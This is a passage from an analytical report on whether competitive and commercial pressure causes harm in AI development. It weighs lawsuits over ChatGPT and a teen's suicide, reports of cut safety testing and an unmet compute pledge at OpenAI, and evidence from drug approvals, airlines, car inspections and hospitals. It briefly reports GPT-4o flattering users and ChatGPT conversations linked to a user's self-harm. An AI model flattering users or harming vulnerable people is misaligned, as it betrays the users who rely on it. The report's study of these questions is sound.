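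The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the first, because a rush in May 2024 does not explain a decision made nine months later, and managers who wanted longer conversations might have loosened the rules however much time they had. A third possibility is that OpenAI changed the rules because it thought encouraging users to seek support and offering them crisis resources, as the new rules told ChatGPT to do, was kinder and safer than a flat refusal. The rise in Adam's use fits the claim about engagement, but a worsening crisis could also have led him to write more.

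### Where the case stands

The Raines' case is still open. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered coordination of about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, including theirs. (The count is 12 in MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) and 13 in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026).) Coordination lets one judge handle shared legal questions and *discovery*, the stage in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions.

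The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated cases by 1 December 2026. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products.

Courts have so far ruled mainly on procedure. The California court found that the cases share questions of law and fact and are complex enough to coordinate (Tech Justice Law Project, *Case Update*). In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a related case because he doubted that the state proceedings would fully resolve it (Daily Journal, 2026). Neither ruling addresses whether OpenAI rushed GPT-4o.

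An earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, got a little further in court. The judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged facts would support a claim if they were true, not whether they are true.

Lawsuits can repeat the same allegations without adding evidence. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the claim about one week of testing and the anonymous remark about the launch party, and adds that OpenAI feared it was falling behind. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats them too. It also quotes former executives Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who accused Altman of lying and creating chaos. Their remarks concern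 his honesty and management, so even sworn testimony to the same effect would not explain why GPT-4o launched on 13 May.

### What the public suits allege about speed

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed to market and commercial gain ahead of users' safety and ignored warnings. This complaint also rests on information and belief, except where it relies on the defendants' public statements. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports a further allegation that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI but provided only 1% to 2%. If true, this would be a telling sign of the company's priorities, but the research concerned future systems and might not have changed how ChatGPT answered a teenager in 2025.

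Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly accusing it of misleading the public about safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states also allege that the company hurried from one model release to the next without enough safety testing. Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, summarises the accusation as a reckless pursuit of profit, which is possible even without competitors.

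The eight states used the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the states' complaints, so the suits are closer to one account than to eight independent ones. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of AI agents. In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

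California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. Scripps News reported the suit on 17 November in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid model development above safety. The complaint directly attributes the breach to an organisational condition, the company's own priorities, and does not blame a competitor.

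Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other non-profits sued the AI developers Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) says the groups aim to stop the development of advanced systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks. They are asking for a court order rather than damages.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* rests on the claim that the developers cannot reliably control their systems and have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm. It warns that the danger grows as the companies make their systems more capable. This argument would also apply to a developer with no rivals or deadlines, so the suit adds little evidence about races between developers. Despite its name, California's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair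 and deceptive business practices in general, and a company can break it without competing with anyone.

### What a jury would decide

Legal tests of causation are narrower than the question of what produced a harm. In a negligence case in California, plaintiffs must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this was a *substantial factor* in the harm. Under the state's standard jury instructions, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. For example, the complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, but this would not by itself defeat his parents' claim.

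A separate question is whether a careful company could have foreseen this kind of harm. In another of the ChatGPT cases, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a user's mental health crisis as the "foreseeable consequence" of a decision to cut testing short and rush the product out. A jury could agree that the harm was foreseeable and still doubt that the missing tests would have prevented it. Haste can also contribute to a harm that nobody could have foreseen, in which case the law may hold no one responsible.

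The Raines also rely on strict product liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. A jury could accept this without deciding whether OpenAI rushed the launch. The court could also reject the claim because it considers ChatGPT a service rather than a product, again without ruling on the launch. The case might therefore not settle what role competition played.

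Plaintiffs have good reasons to emphasise that a release was rushed. California juries can award punitive damages, which are meant to punish, if a company consciously disregarded people's safety. A manager who skipped tests to beat Google is easier to condemn than one who failed to think of the right test. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Time that OpenAI had done "a week of testing instead of months" because it wanted to beat Gemini. OpenAI, in turn, has an incentive to present the launch as careful. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh posted the plaintiffs' request to coordinate the cases in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and warned readers that it was "a partisan presentation".

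Discovery could provide much better evidence. The original launch plan would show whether OpenAI moved the date, and managers could explain under oath why they chose 13 May. But lawyers look for the most damaging message among thousands, so a message quoted in a later filing may not represent the discussion around it. Companies also resist handing over documents. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas about the breach with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, though this is only the Attorney General's account.

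Families who sue have to disclose information too. OpenAI reportedly asked the Raines for a list of attendees at Adam's memorial service (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case*). The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment". Requests like this may discourage other families from suing, and the evidence their lawsuits could have produced might never come out.

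Many lawsuits settle before a jury reaches a verdict. The October suits resemble earlier ones against Meta, which settled with states in August 2026. A settlement usually leaves causation undecided, and its terms can keep documents confidential. Companies have most reason to settle when their documents are most damaging, so public trials may give too low an estimate of how often deadlines or rivals influenced a release.

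## Surveys, interviews and staffing figures from AI organisations

Unlike lawyers, who examine one company's files, researchers can put the same questions to staff at many companies, including companies that nobody has sued.

### Interviews and surveys of practitioners

The earliest of these studies concern "responsible AI", the work of finding and reducing harms such as bias in a company's products. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most often described their organisations as reactive, acting only after bad publicity or under pressure from regulators. In several cases, managers created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated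 possible bias in models being prepared for release.

Deadlines feature more prominently in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product managers controlled the time and money for ethics work, and they resisted advice that would delay a launch. One interviewee recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Executives set launch dates to beat investors' expectations. Teams also tended to wait until they had trained a model before consulting ethics staff, so a later launch date might not help much if that habit continued.

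Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. Most of the concerns were about what the software was for, such as military use or advertising, rather than haste. Money worries, work visas, hostile managers and company incentives limited what engineers could do. A few succeeded anyway, including one who refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Managers then reconsidered whether they needed the update.

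None of these samples can show how common such pressure is. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns and warn against drawing conclusions about prevalence. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with grievances may be more willing to talk, which would exaggerate the problem, but those who know most may be the least free to speak.

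In a larger 2024 survey of 421 software developers, more than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer (IT Brew, 2026). This is only weak evidence about rushed work, because a developer can also regret a product that the company tested thoroughly and released on time.

### Projects that organisations abandon

Incentives can also stop a project. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) compared two sets of cases to find out why organisations abandon AI systems. The first set was 91 abandoned systems they found among the 2,109 entries in the AIAAIC repository. The second came from a survey of 28 practitioners, who described 12 abandoned projects and five that went ahead although the practitioner thought they should have been stopped.

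| Factor in favour of abandoning the system | 91 database cases | 17 survey cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people affected, experts or others | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Technical and development problems | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Limited resources | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 or 10 | 9 |

(Where the table has two numbers, the paper gives one in its text and the other in its summary table.)

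"Organisational dynamics" includes changed priorities, customers who do not want the product and weak support from leaders. It applies to about half of the survey cases but at most 11% of the database cases. This difference could arise because news reports miss much of what happens inside companies. However, organisations had already released 85% of the systems in the database cases, while most of the survey projects ended before release. The survey also gave practitioners a list of factors to tick, which may have prompted them to mention more.

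One organisation in the survey started building a language model to compete with others in its industry, but abandoned the project because it lacked enough computing power and data and found it cheaper or easier to use an outside supplier. In one of the five projects that went ahead, the pressure came from a customer rather than a competitor. A practitioner warned that a system for reading leases might invent details, but the client preferred a solution that used AI.

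A staff shortage can even help an engineer stop risky work. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees was worried about a project to identify people from their faces. He persuaded his managers to switch to checking whether two pictures showed the same person, partly by arguing that the team was too understaffed for the harder task.

### Testing time at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports the sources as saying that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing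 shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a different reason from one person involved in testing o3: "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster".

The number of days is a crude measure of testing. OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests can be much faster, so a shorter period need not mean less testing. But some problems take time to find. According to one of the newspaper's sources, testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work. They might find the same capabilities faster in a later model because they would know what to look for, but this knowledge would not help them find new ones.

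OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training on specialist data to see how far someone could misuse them, for example to develop a biological weapon. The Financial Times also reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini includes such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. This is better evidence than the number of days because it identifies a particular test and the models that did not undergo it. The tests need special datasets and outside experts, so cost, as well as haste, may explain why newer models did not get them. None of these accounts describes a harm that the tests would have prevented.

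Much of the coverage, including Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), repeats the Financial Times story without adding independent evidence. However, the story is similar to what insiders said a year earlier about GPT-4o's single week of tests.

### What "understaffed" means

People who call a safety team understaffed may mean that it is a small share of the company, that it has too much work or that it has left something undone. Suppose a company with 100 employees, including 10 safety testers, releases two products a year. It then grows to 1,000 employees, including 40 testers, and releases 20 products a year. The number of testers has quadrupled, but their share of employees has fallen from 10% to 4%. There are now two testers per product instead of five, though some products may be minor updates that need little testing. These figures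 don't show whether the company skipped any tests.

Reports about disbanded teams are just as hard to interpret. Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that OpenAI's superalignment team had about 25 members left when the company broke it up in May 2024 and moved them to other work. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI also dismantled its mission alignment team, whose purpose was to ensure that very advanced AI benefits humanity. When Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams in 2023, it said it had moved individual staff into product teams, according to *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024).

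Moving safety staff closer to a product may help them find problems sooner. It may also make them answer to the manager responsible for the launch date, and a count of staff does not show which effect the move has had. Counts can also miss people who do the work unofficially, such as the volunteers in Rakova and colleagues' study who looked for bias.

METR, an outside evaluator that took part in the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, had 35 staff in August 2026 and offered salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR had far more work than it could do and could raise the money it needed, but could not find enough qualified people. A team can stay small even when its leaders want it to grow, so its size is weak evidence of their priorities.

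SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff to oversee Anthropic and lacks independence and authority. More staff would not give METR independence or authority, and would not have widened the scope of the Hugging Face inquiry.

A low headcount is useful evidence when an investigator can connect it to a missed check. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never consulted his company's fairness team because small teams could not audit every product. His account connects the team's size to missed reviews, although he also said that he had felt no need for them. In the Uber investigation, the NTSB went further, because it could say what a second person in the car might have done. Similarly, the OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face breach identified the missing monitoring, which a count of security staff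 would not have revealed.

### The 20% computing pledge

Safety researchers also need computing power, or "compute", to run their experiments. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to this, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

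One of these people said that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 is 100 units, the promise could have meant:

- 20 units in each of the four years
- 5 units a year, making 20 in total
- 1 or 2 units a year at first, with most of the 20 in the fourth year

The team lasted about ten months. At a steady rate, it should have received about 17 units under the first reading and 4 under the second, but under the third it might have been owed less than 2. Florida's lawsuit alleges that it received 1% to 2%, which would break the promise under the first two readings but perhaps not the third. Even if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year, it would have needed somebody to use it, and it disbanded the team in the first year.

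The sources disagreed about when the team's problems with access to computing power started. Five said that access became worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and then lost influence as Altman returned. Their account suggests that internal politics was a cause. Another source said that the problems had existed from the beginning, which fits a general shortage of chips or a low priority for the research. Jan Leike, the other co-leader, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This points to commercial incentives, but not specifically to pressure from a rival.

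According to one source, the shortage prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. This is some evidence that work was left undone, but not that any harm resulted.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Departing employees had to sign agreements under which the company could take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the terms. While the agreements were in force, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

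### What employees feared in 2026

Employees became more outspoken in 2026. 金融界 reports that more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter in July warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. In September, Fortune (2026) reported the views of Marks, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. He said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He did not say which of these two pressures mattered more.

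*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Its sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

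OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The article is good evidence of serious disagreement inside both companies, but it does not show what share of employees hold these views, because Mills relied on sources and did not survey the staff. The fear about profits also concerns a decision that executives had not yet made. Safety concerns did affect at least one earlier release. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August over potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

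Surveys could provide better evidence about the effects of pressure if they asked about events as well as opinions. For example, researchers could ask everyone who worked on a release which planned tests the team shortened or dropped, and what reason managers gave at the time. They could then check the answers against the project's records and compare releases that faced a close rival with releases that did not. Companies would have to waive their confidentiality agreements, and a company would have less reason to do so if it had dropped many tests.

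## Experiments and evidence from other industries

In other industries, researchers have already compared similar work done under different amounts of pressure. They have studied drug regulators, airlines, employers, vehicle inspectors and hospitals, whose records cover ordinary cases as well as failures. For example, airlines log every departure, so researchers can calculate the accident rate per flight.

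### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has had to finish about 90% of them by set deadlines. The deadline for priority drugs is six months. For other drugs it was 12 months until 1997, when Congress shortened it to 10. If the FDA missed too many deadlines, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars.

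The review deadlines introduced in 1992 changed when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made decisions on new drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the deadlines, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before 1992.

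The effect of the rush on drug safety is harder to establish. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs approved near a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They checked whether each drug was later withdrawn from the market or given a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. They first reported such problems for 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others.

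The FDA objected that the data had errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed many. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. These are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few missing warnings make a real difference. The correction reduced the ratio between the two groups' rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

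In their longer follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues analysed 337 drugs and allowed for the disease each one treated, its novelty and the company's experience. Approval in the two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a new black-box warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. (For rare events, a ratio of odds is close to a ratio of probabilities.)

The timing of these approvals was not random. A drug with puzzling trial results may take longer to review, and it might have caused problems whenever the FDA approved it. Carpenter and colleagues also compared drugs that were similar on the characteristics they could measure, but they accept that unmeasured differences could remain. Some difficult drugs miss the deadline altogether and so fall into the comparison group, which makes it somewhat less likely that differences between the drugs explain the result.

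Rushed labelling and less outside review are plausible ways that haste did the damage. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before the agency's outside advisers. A later black-box warning may therefore mean that the FDA wrote the first label too quickly, not that it should have refused the drug. The dropped test in the invented chatbot case was likewise one of the last steps before launch.

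*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even though these are not official deadlines. Drugs approved in these surges later had more adverse effects, including deaths, and the most rushed drugs had the worst outcomes. The comparison is cleaner because the dates have little to do with medicine, although reviewers can still choose which files to finish before a holiday.

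The two sets of results are not fully consistent. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, Cohen and colleagues found that the official deadlines did not explain the surge in adverse effects. The FDA replied that almost 40% of its approvals came in December in the years before the 1992 law, and that it had since spread them out more. If so, the official deadlines may have reduced the December rush while creating another kind. In its reply, the FDA did not address whether the drugs approved in December were less safe.

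None of these studies involves competition, since only the FDA approves American drugs. They bear on the later part of the causal chain, in which a fixed deadline weakens a check and the weaker check leads to harm. They also measure the harms of deadlines but not the benefits. Faster reviews bring useful medicines to patients sooner, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

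### Profits, targets and accidents

Less profitable airlines have somewhat more accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) used data on 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin matters because crashes are expensive, so accidents and profits in the same year could be linked even if profits had no effect on safety.

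A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. In the basic analysis, the estimate is imprecise and falls just short of statistical significance. But it grew larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so the pattern is unlikely to have arisen only because good managers improve both profits and safety.

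The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, where the same rise in margin was associated with roughly 14% to 19% fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that smaller carriers may have more freedom to vary what they spend on safety, or that regulators watch the largest ones more closely.

Rose also looked at incidents, hazardous events that end without serious injury or damage. For large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents, so a higher count could indicate better safety. Anyone who ranks AI developers by their published incidents faces the same problem.

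BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, in which accidents were most likely when profits were close to an airline's target. For every 10% that performance departed from the target, in either direction, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. This agrees with Rose for airlines above their target but not for those below it. One possible reason is that managers cut corners when a little extra effort might get them to the target, and have less reason to do so once it is out of reach.

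Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) found that workplace injuries are more common when companies face pressure to meet earnings forecasts. Stock analysts make these forecasts, and investors can punish even a narrow miss. Caskey and Ozel compared companies that met or just beat the forecast with those that missed it or beat it comfortably. Their sample had 35,350 observations, each covering one workplace in one year, from 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

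*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were about 12% higher in companies that only just met earnings expectations. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5% to 15%. In these companies, injuries rose with output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision.

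A busy year probably doesn't explain both the good earnings and the extra injuries, because companies that beat their forecasts comfortably were presumably busy too, and they had fewer injuries. A more serious weakness is that Caskey and Ozel could not observe pressure directly. They inferred it when a company narrowly reached its forecast, so a company that strained to reach its forecast and failed was counted as unpressured. That error would probably make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

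The size of an effect also matters when explaining a single injury. Suppose the whole 12% difference is due to pressure, and pressure never prevents an injury. Then a company that would have had 100 injuries has 112, and pressure accounts for about one in nine. Blaming the earnings target for any particular injury would usually be wrong. Under the same assumptions, the corrected drug figures imply that the rush caused two in three severe problems near a deadline.

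### Vehicle inspectors who compete for customers

Studies of vehicle inspection come closest to isolating the effect of competition. Many governments license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass and can choose which garage to use, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in that choice. A garage that fails too many cars may lose customers to a nearby competitor.

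Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities in New York, where the state fixes the price of a test. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars. The effect was larger for cars whose results were easiest to fake, and smaller at facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave. Both patterns are consistent with leniency to keep business, and cleaner cars in some neighbourhoods would not explain either. New facilities, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient.

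The effect was also tiny. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found that one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate for cars in New York by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 93%. Even if every extra pass was fraudulent, the added competitor led to fraud for fewer than one in 70 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

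Barahona and colleagues found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may inspect cars in each area. Between 2013 and 2024, it added competitors in 13 markets. Using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, the researchers compared pass rates before and after a new company entered with those in markets that had not yet gained a competitor. The same cars and the same inspection companies appear on both sides of the comparison.

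A new competitor raised the overall pass rate at existing car inspection companies by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the pollution test alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so inspectors failed about half as many cars on that test. Pass rates began to climb at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently because the existing companies wanted a reputation for leniency by the time drivers had a choice. Air pollution measured at nearby monitoring stations rose by about 20%.

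Inspections also became 26% shorter, but Barahona and colleagues could not tell whether this was better service or less careful work. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's reported cut in testing time from months to days.

They argue that the results for New York and Chile differ so much because most of the damage occurs when a monopoly gains its first competitor. After that, many garages are already passing cars they should fail, and one more competitor makes little difference. When they applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, they found almost no effect either. So a study that compares crowded markets with slightly more crowded ones could miss a large effect of competition.

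Cars also passed Chile's brake and safety checks more often once an inspection station faced a new competitor, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that owners notice mechanical faults without an inspection, and then repair them or drive more carefully. Accidents also have many other causes, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

### English hospitals that competed and improved

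Competition between English hospitals seems to have saved lives. In 2006 the government let patients who needed planned treatment choose between hospitals. Hospitals could not compete on price, because the National Health Service paid a fixed national price for each type of treatment, but they received more money if they drew more patients.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals before and after the 2006 reform. The reform exposed hospitals in large cities to several rivals, while those in remote areas faced hardly any because their patients had nowhere else to go. If competition mattered, the two groups should have diverged after the reform.

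Death rates fell further at hospitals that were more exposed to competition, patients went home sooner and costs did not rise. In a market that was 10% less concentrated, the death rate after heart attacks was about 3% lower. Death rates measure harm as directly as any outcome in the studies above but, unlike those studies, this result links more competition to less harm.

Critics of this evidence have asked why heart-attack deaths should respond to patient choice, since an ambulance crew decides where to take the patient. The usual answer is that these deaths indicate how well a hospital is run in general. They are also a useful measure because a hospital cannot improve its figures by attracting healthier heart-attack patients. A harder objection is that city hospitals may have been improving faster for other reasons, such as earlier access to new treatments. Researchers would then mistake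 that improvement for an effect of competition.

An earlier English experiment had the opposite result. In the 1990s local health authorities bought care on patients' behalf and could bargain over the price. Propper, Burgess and Gossage found in 2008 that hospitals facing more competition in those years had higher death rates after heart attacks but shorter waiting times. Buyers could see prices and waiting lists but not death rates, which nobody published, and hospitals apparently improved the visible measures at the expense of patients' survival.

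### Why competition helps in one market and harms in another

A fixed price cannot be the whole explanation, because prices were fixed or regulated in New York, in Chile and in England after 2006. When companies cannot undercut one another, they compete on whatever else their customers value, such as survival for patients or a certificate for drivers.

| Market | What buyers wanted and could judge | Who bore the harm | Price | What more competition went with |
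|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution checks, Chile | A pass | Mostly other people | Regulated | More passes, more pollution |
| Safety checks, Chile | A pass, but also working brakes | Owners and other road users | Regulated | More passes, no detected rise in accidents |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Good care, which patients and their doctors could partly judge | Patients | Fixed | Fewer deaths |
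| English hospitals in the 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Patients | Negotiable | More deaths, shorter waits |
| US airlines after 1978 | Low fares; safety was hard to judge | Passengers and crew | Free | No detected rise in accident risk |

The airline row shows why the table should not be treated as a formula. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling fares and routes, and airlines began to compete hard on price. Rose found no sign that accident risk increased, even though passengers can hardly compare the maintenance of two airlines. Improvements in aircraft over the same period could have hidden a modest effect, but the airlines also remained under the safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration. The transport economist Savage notes that safety is arguably an airline's most important quality, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly.

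Caskey and Ozel found that the link between earnings targets and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and in companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. The pressure to meet forecasts was presumably much the same in these settings as elsewhere, so the results suggest that managers take more notice of failures when the company itself soon bears the consequences.

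### Simulated races in the laboratory

The field studies do not establish whether pressure itself changed people's decisions or merely accompanied something else that did. A laboratory experiment can test this more directly because the experimenter sets the rewards and risks. In the 2026 experiment with an idealised AI race, people who fell behind turned to unsafe development. That would fit the greater leniency of New York's new garages, which had little business to lose. It fits less well with the airlines that were safest when far from their targets, unless players who were behind still thought they could catch up.

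Bennett and colleagues cite several experiments, published between 1978 and 2012, that also link competition to unethical behaviour. Together with the AI race game, these make it credible that competition can change how individuals behave, though not necessarily how organisations behave.

The outcome measured in the race game was also a choice that the rules defined as unsafe, and no one used a faulty product or got hurt. Neither that experiment nor any of the field studies measured harm from a real AI system. Having AI agents play the developers would make such games cheap to repeat, but the results would show how the models behave when asked to play a developer, which may differ from how a board of directors behaves.

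### When the findings would carry over to AI developers

Whether AI resembles pollution checks or hospitals depends on the harm. A company that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions can test the answers and switch supplier if they are wrong, so competition could well improve that kind of reliability. Competition is less likely to prevent flattery, because users of GPT-4o liked the version that flattered them, much as drivers like an easy inspection. In the Hugging Face breach, the damage fell on another company that had no part in the test. Pollution checks are the closer comparison for harms of that sort, unless courts or regulators make the developer pay.

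AI developers can also compete on price, features and speed, which buyers notice immediately, so they resemble the English hospitals of the 1990s more than those of 2006. Published safety results could lead developers to compete more on safety, as long as buyers trust the results and care about what they measure. A developer that chooses which results to publish can improve those scores and neglect everything else.

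The number of existing competitors also matters. If AI is like vehicle inspection in Chile, most of the effect of competition may have come with the second or third serious developer. A new entrant today might then change very little, and a researcher who found no effect could wrongly conclude that competition was harmless. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that competition was harmful by relying on the Chilean pattern, which may not apply to companies that make a product instead of certifying one.

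The inspection studies apply more directly to the outside bodies that evaluate AI models. A developer that can choose its evaluator may look for a lenient one, a practice that accountants call "audit shopping". If evaluators depend on developers for future work, having more evaluators could make this worse. For vehicle inspection, Barahona and colleagues propose either giving each area a single inspector or assigning drivers to a station and charging them to switch. A regulator could assign evaluators to AI developers. This would remove the incentive to please the developer, but would not by itself give an evaluator enough time or access to do the work.

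The evidence on targets transfers most easily to AI, because the effect of a target does not depend on having a rival. AI companies also have launch dates and investors, and their staff also work faster or skip steps to meet a date. But the size of the effect could be different, because the FDA's reviewers were checking someone else's product under rules set by Congress, while an AI developer checks its own product and can usually move its own deadline. The developer therefore has more freedom to delay a launch, but also to drop a test.

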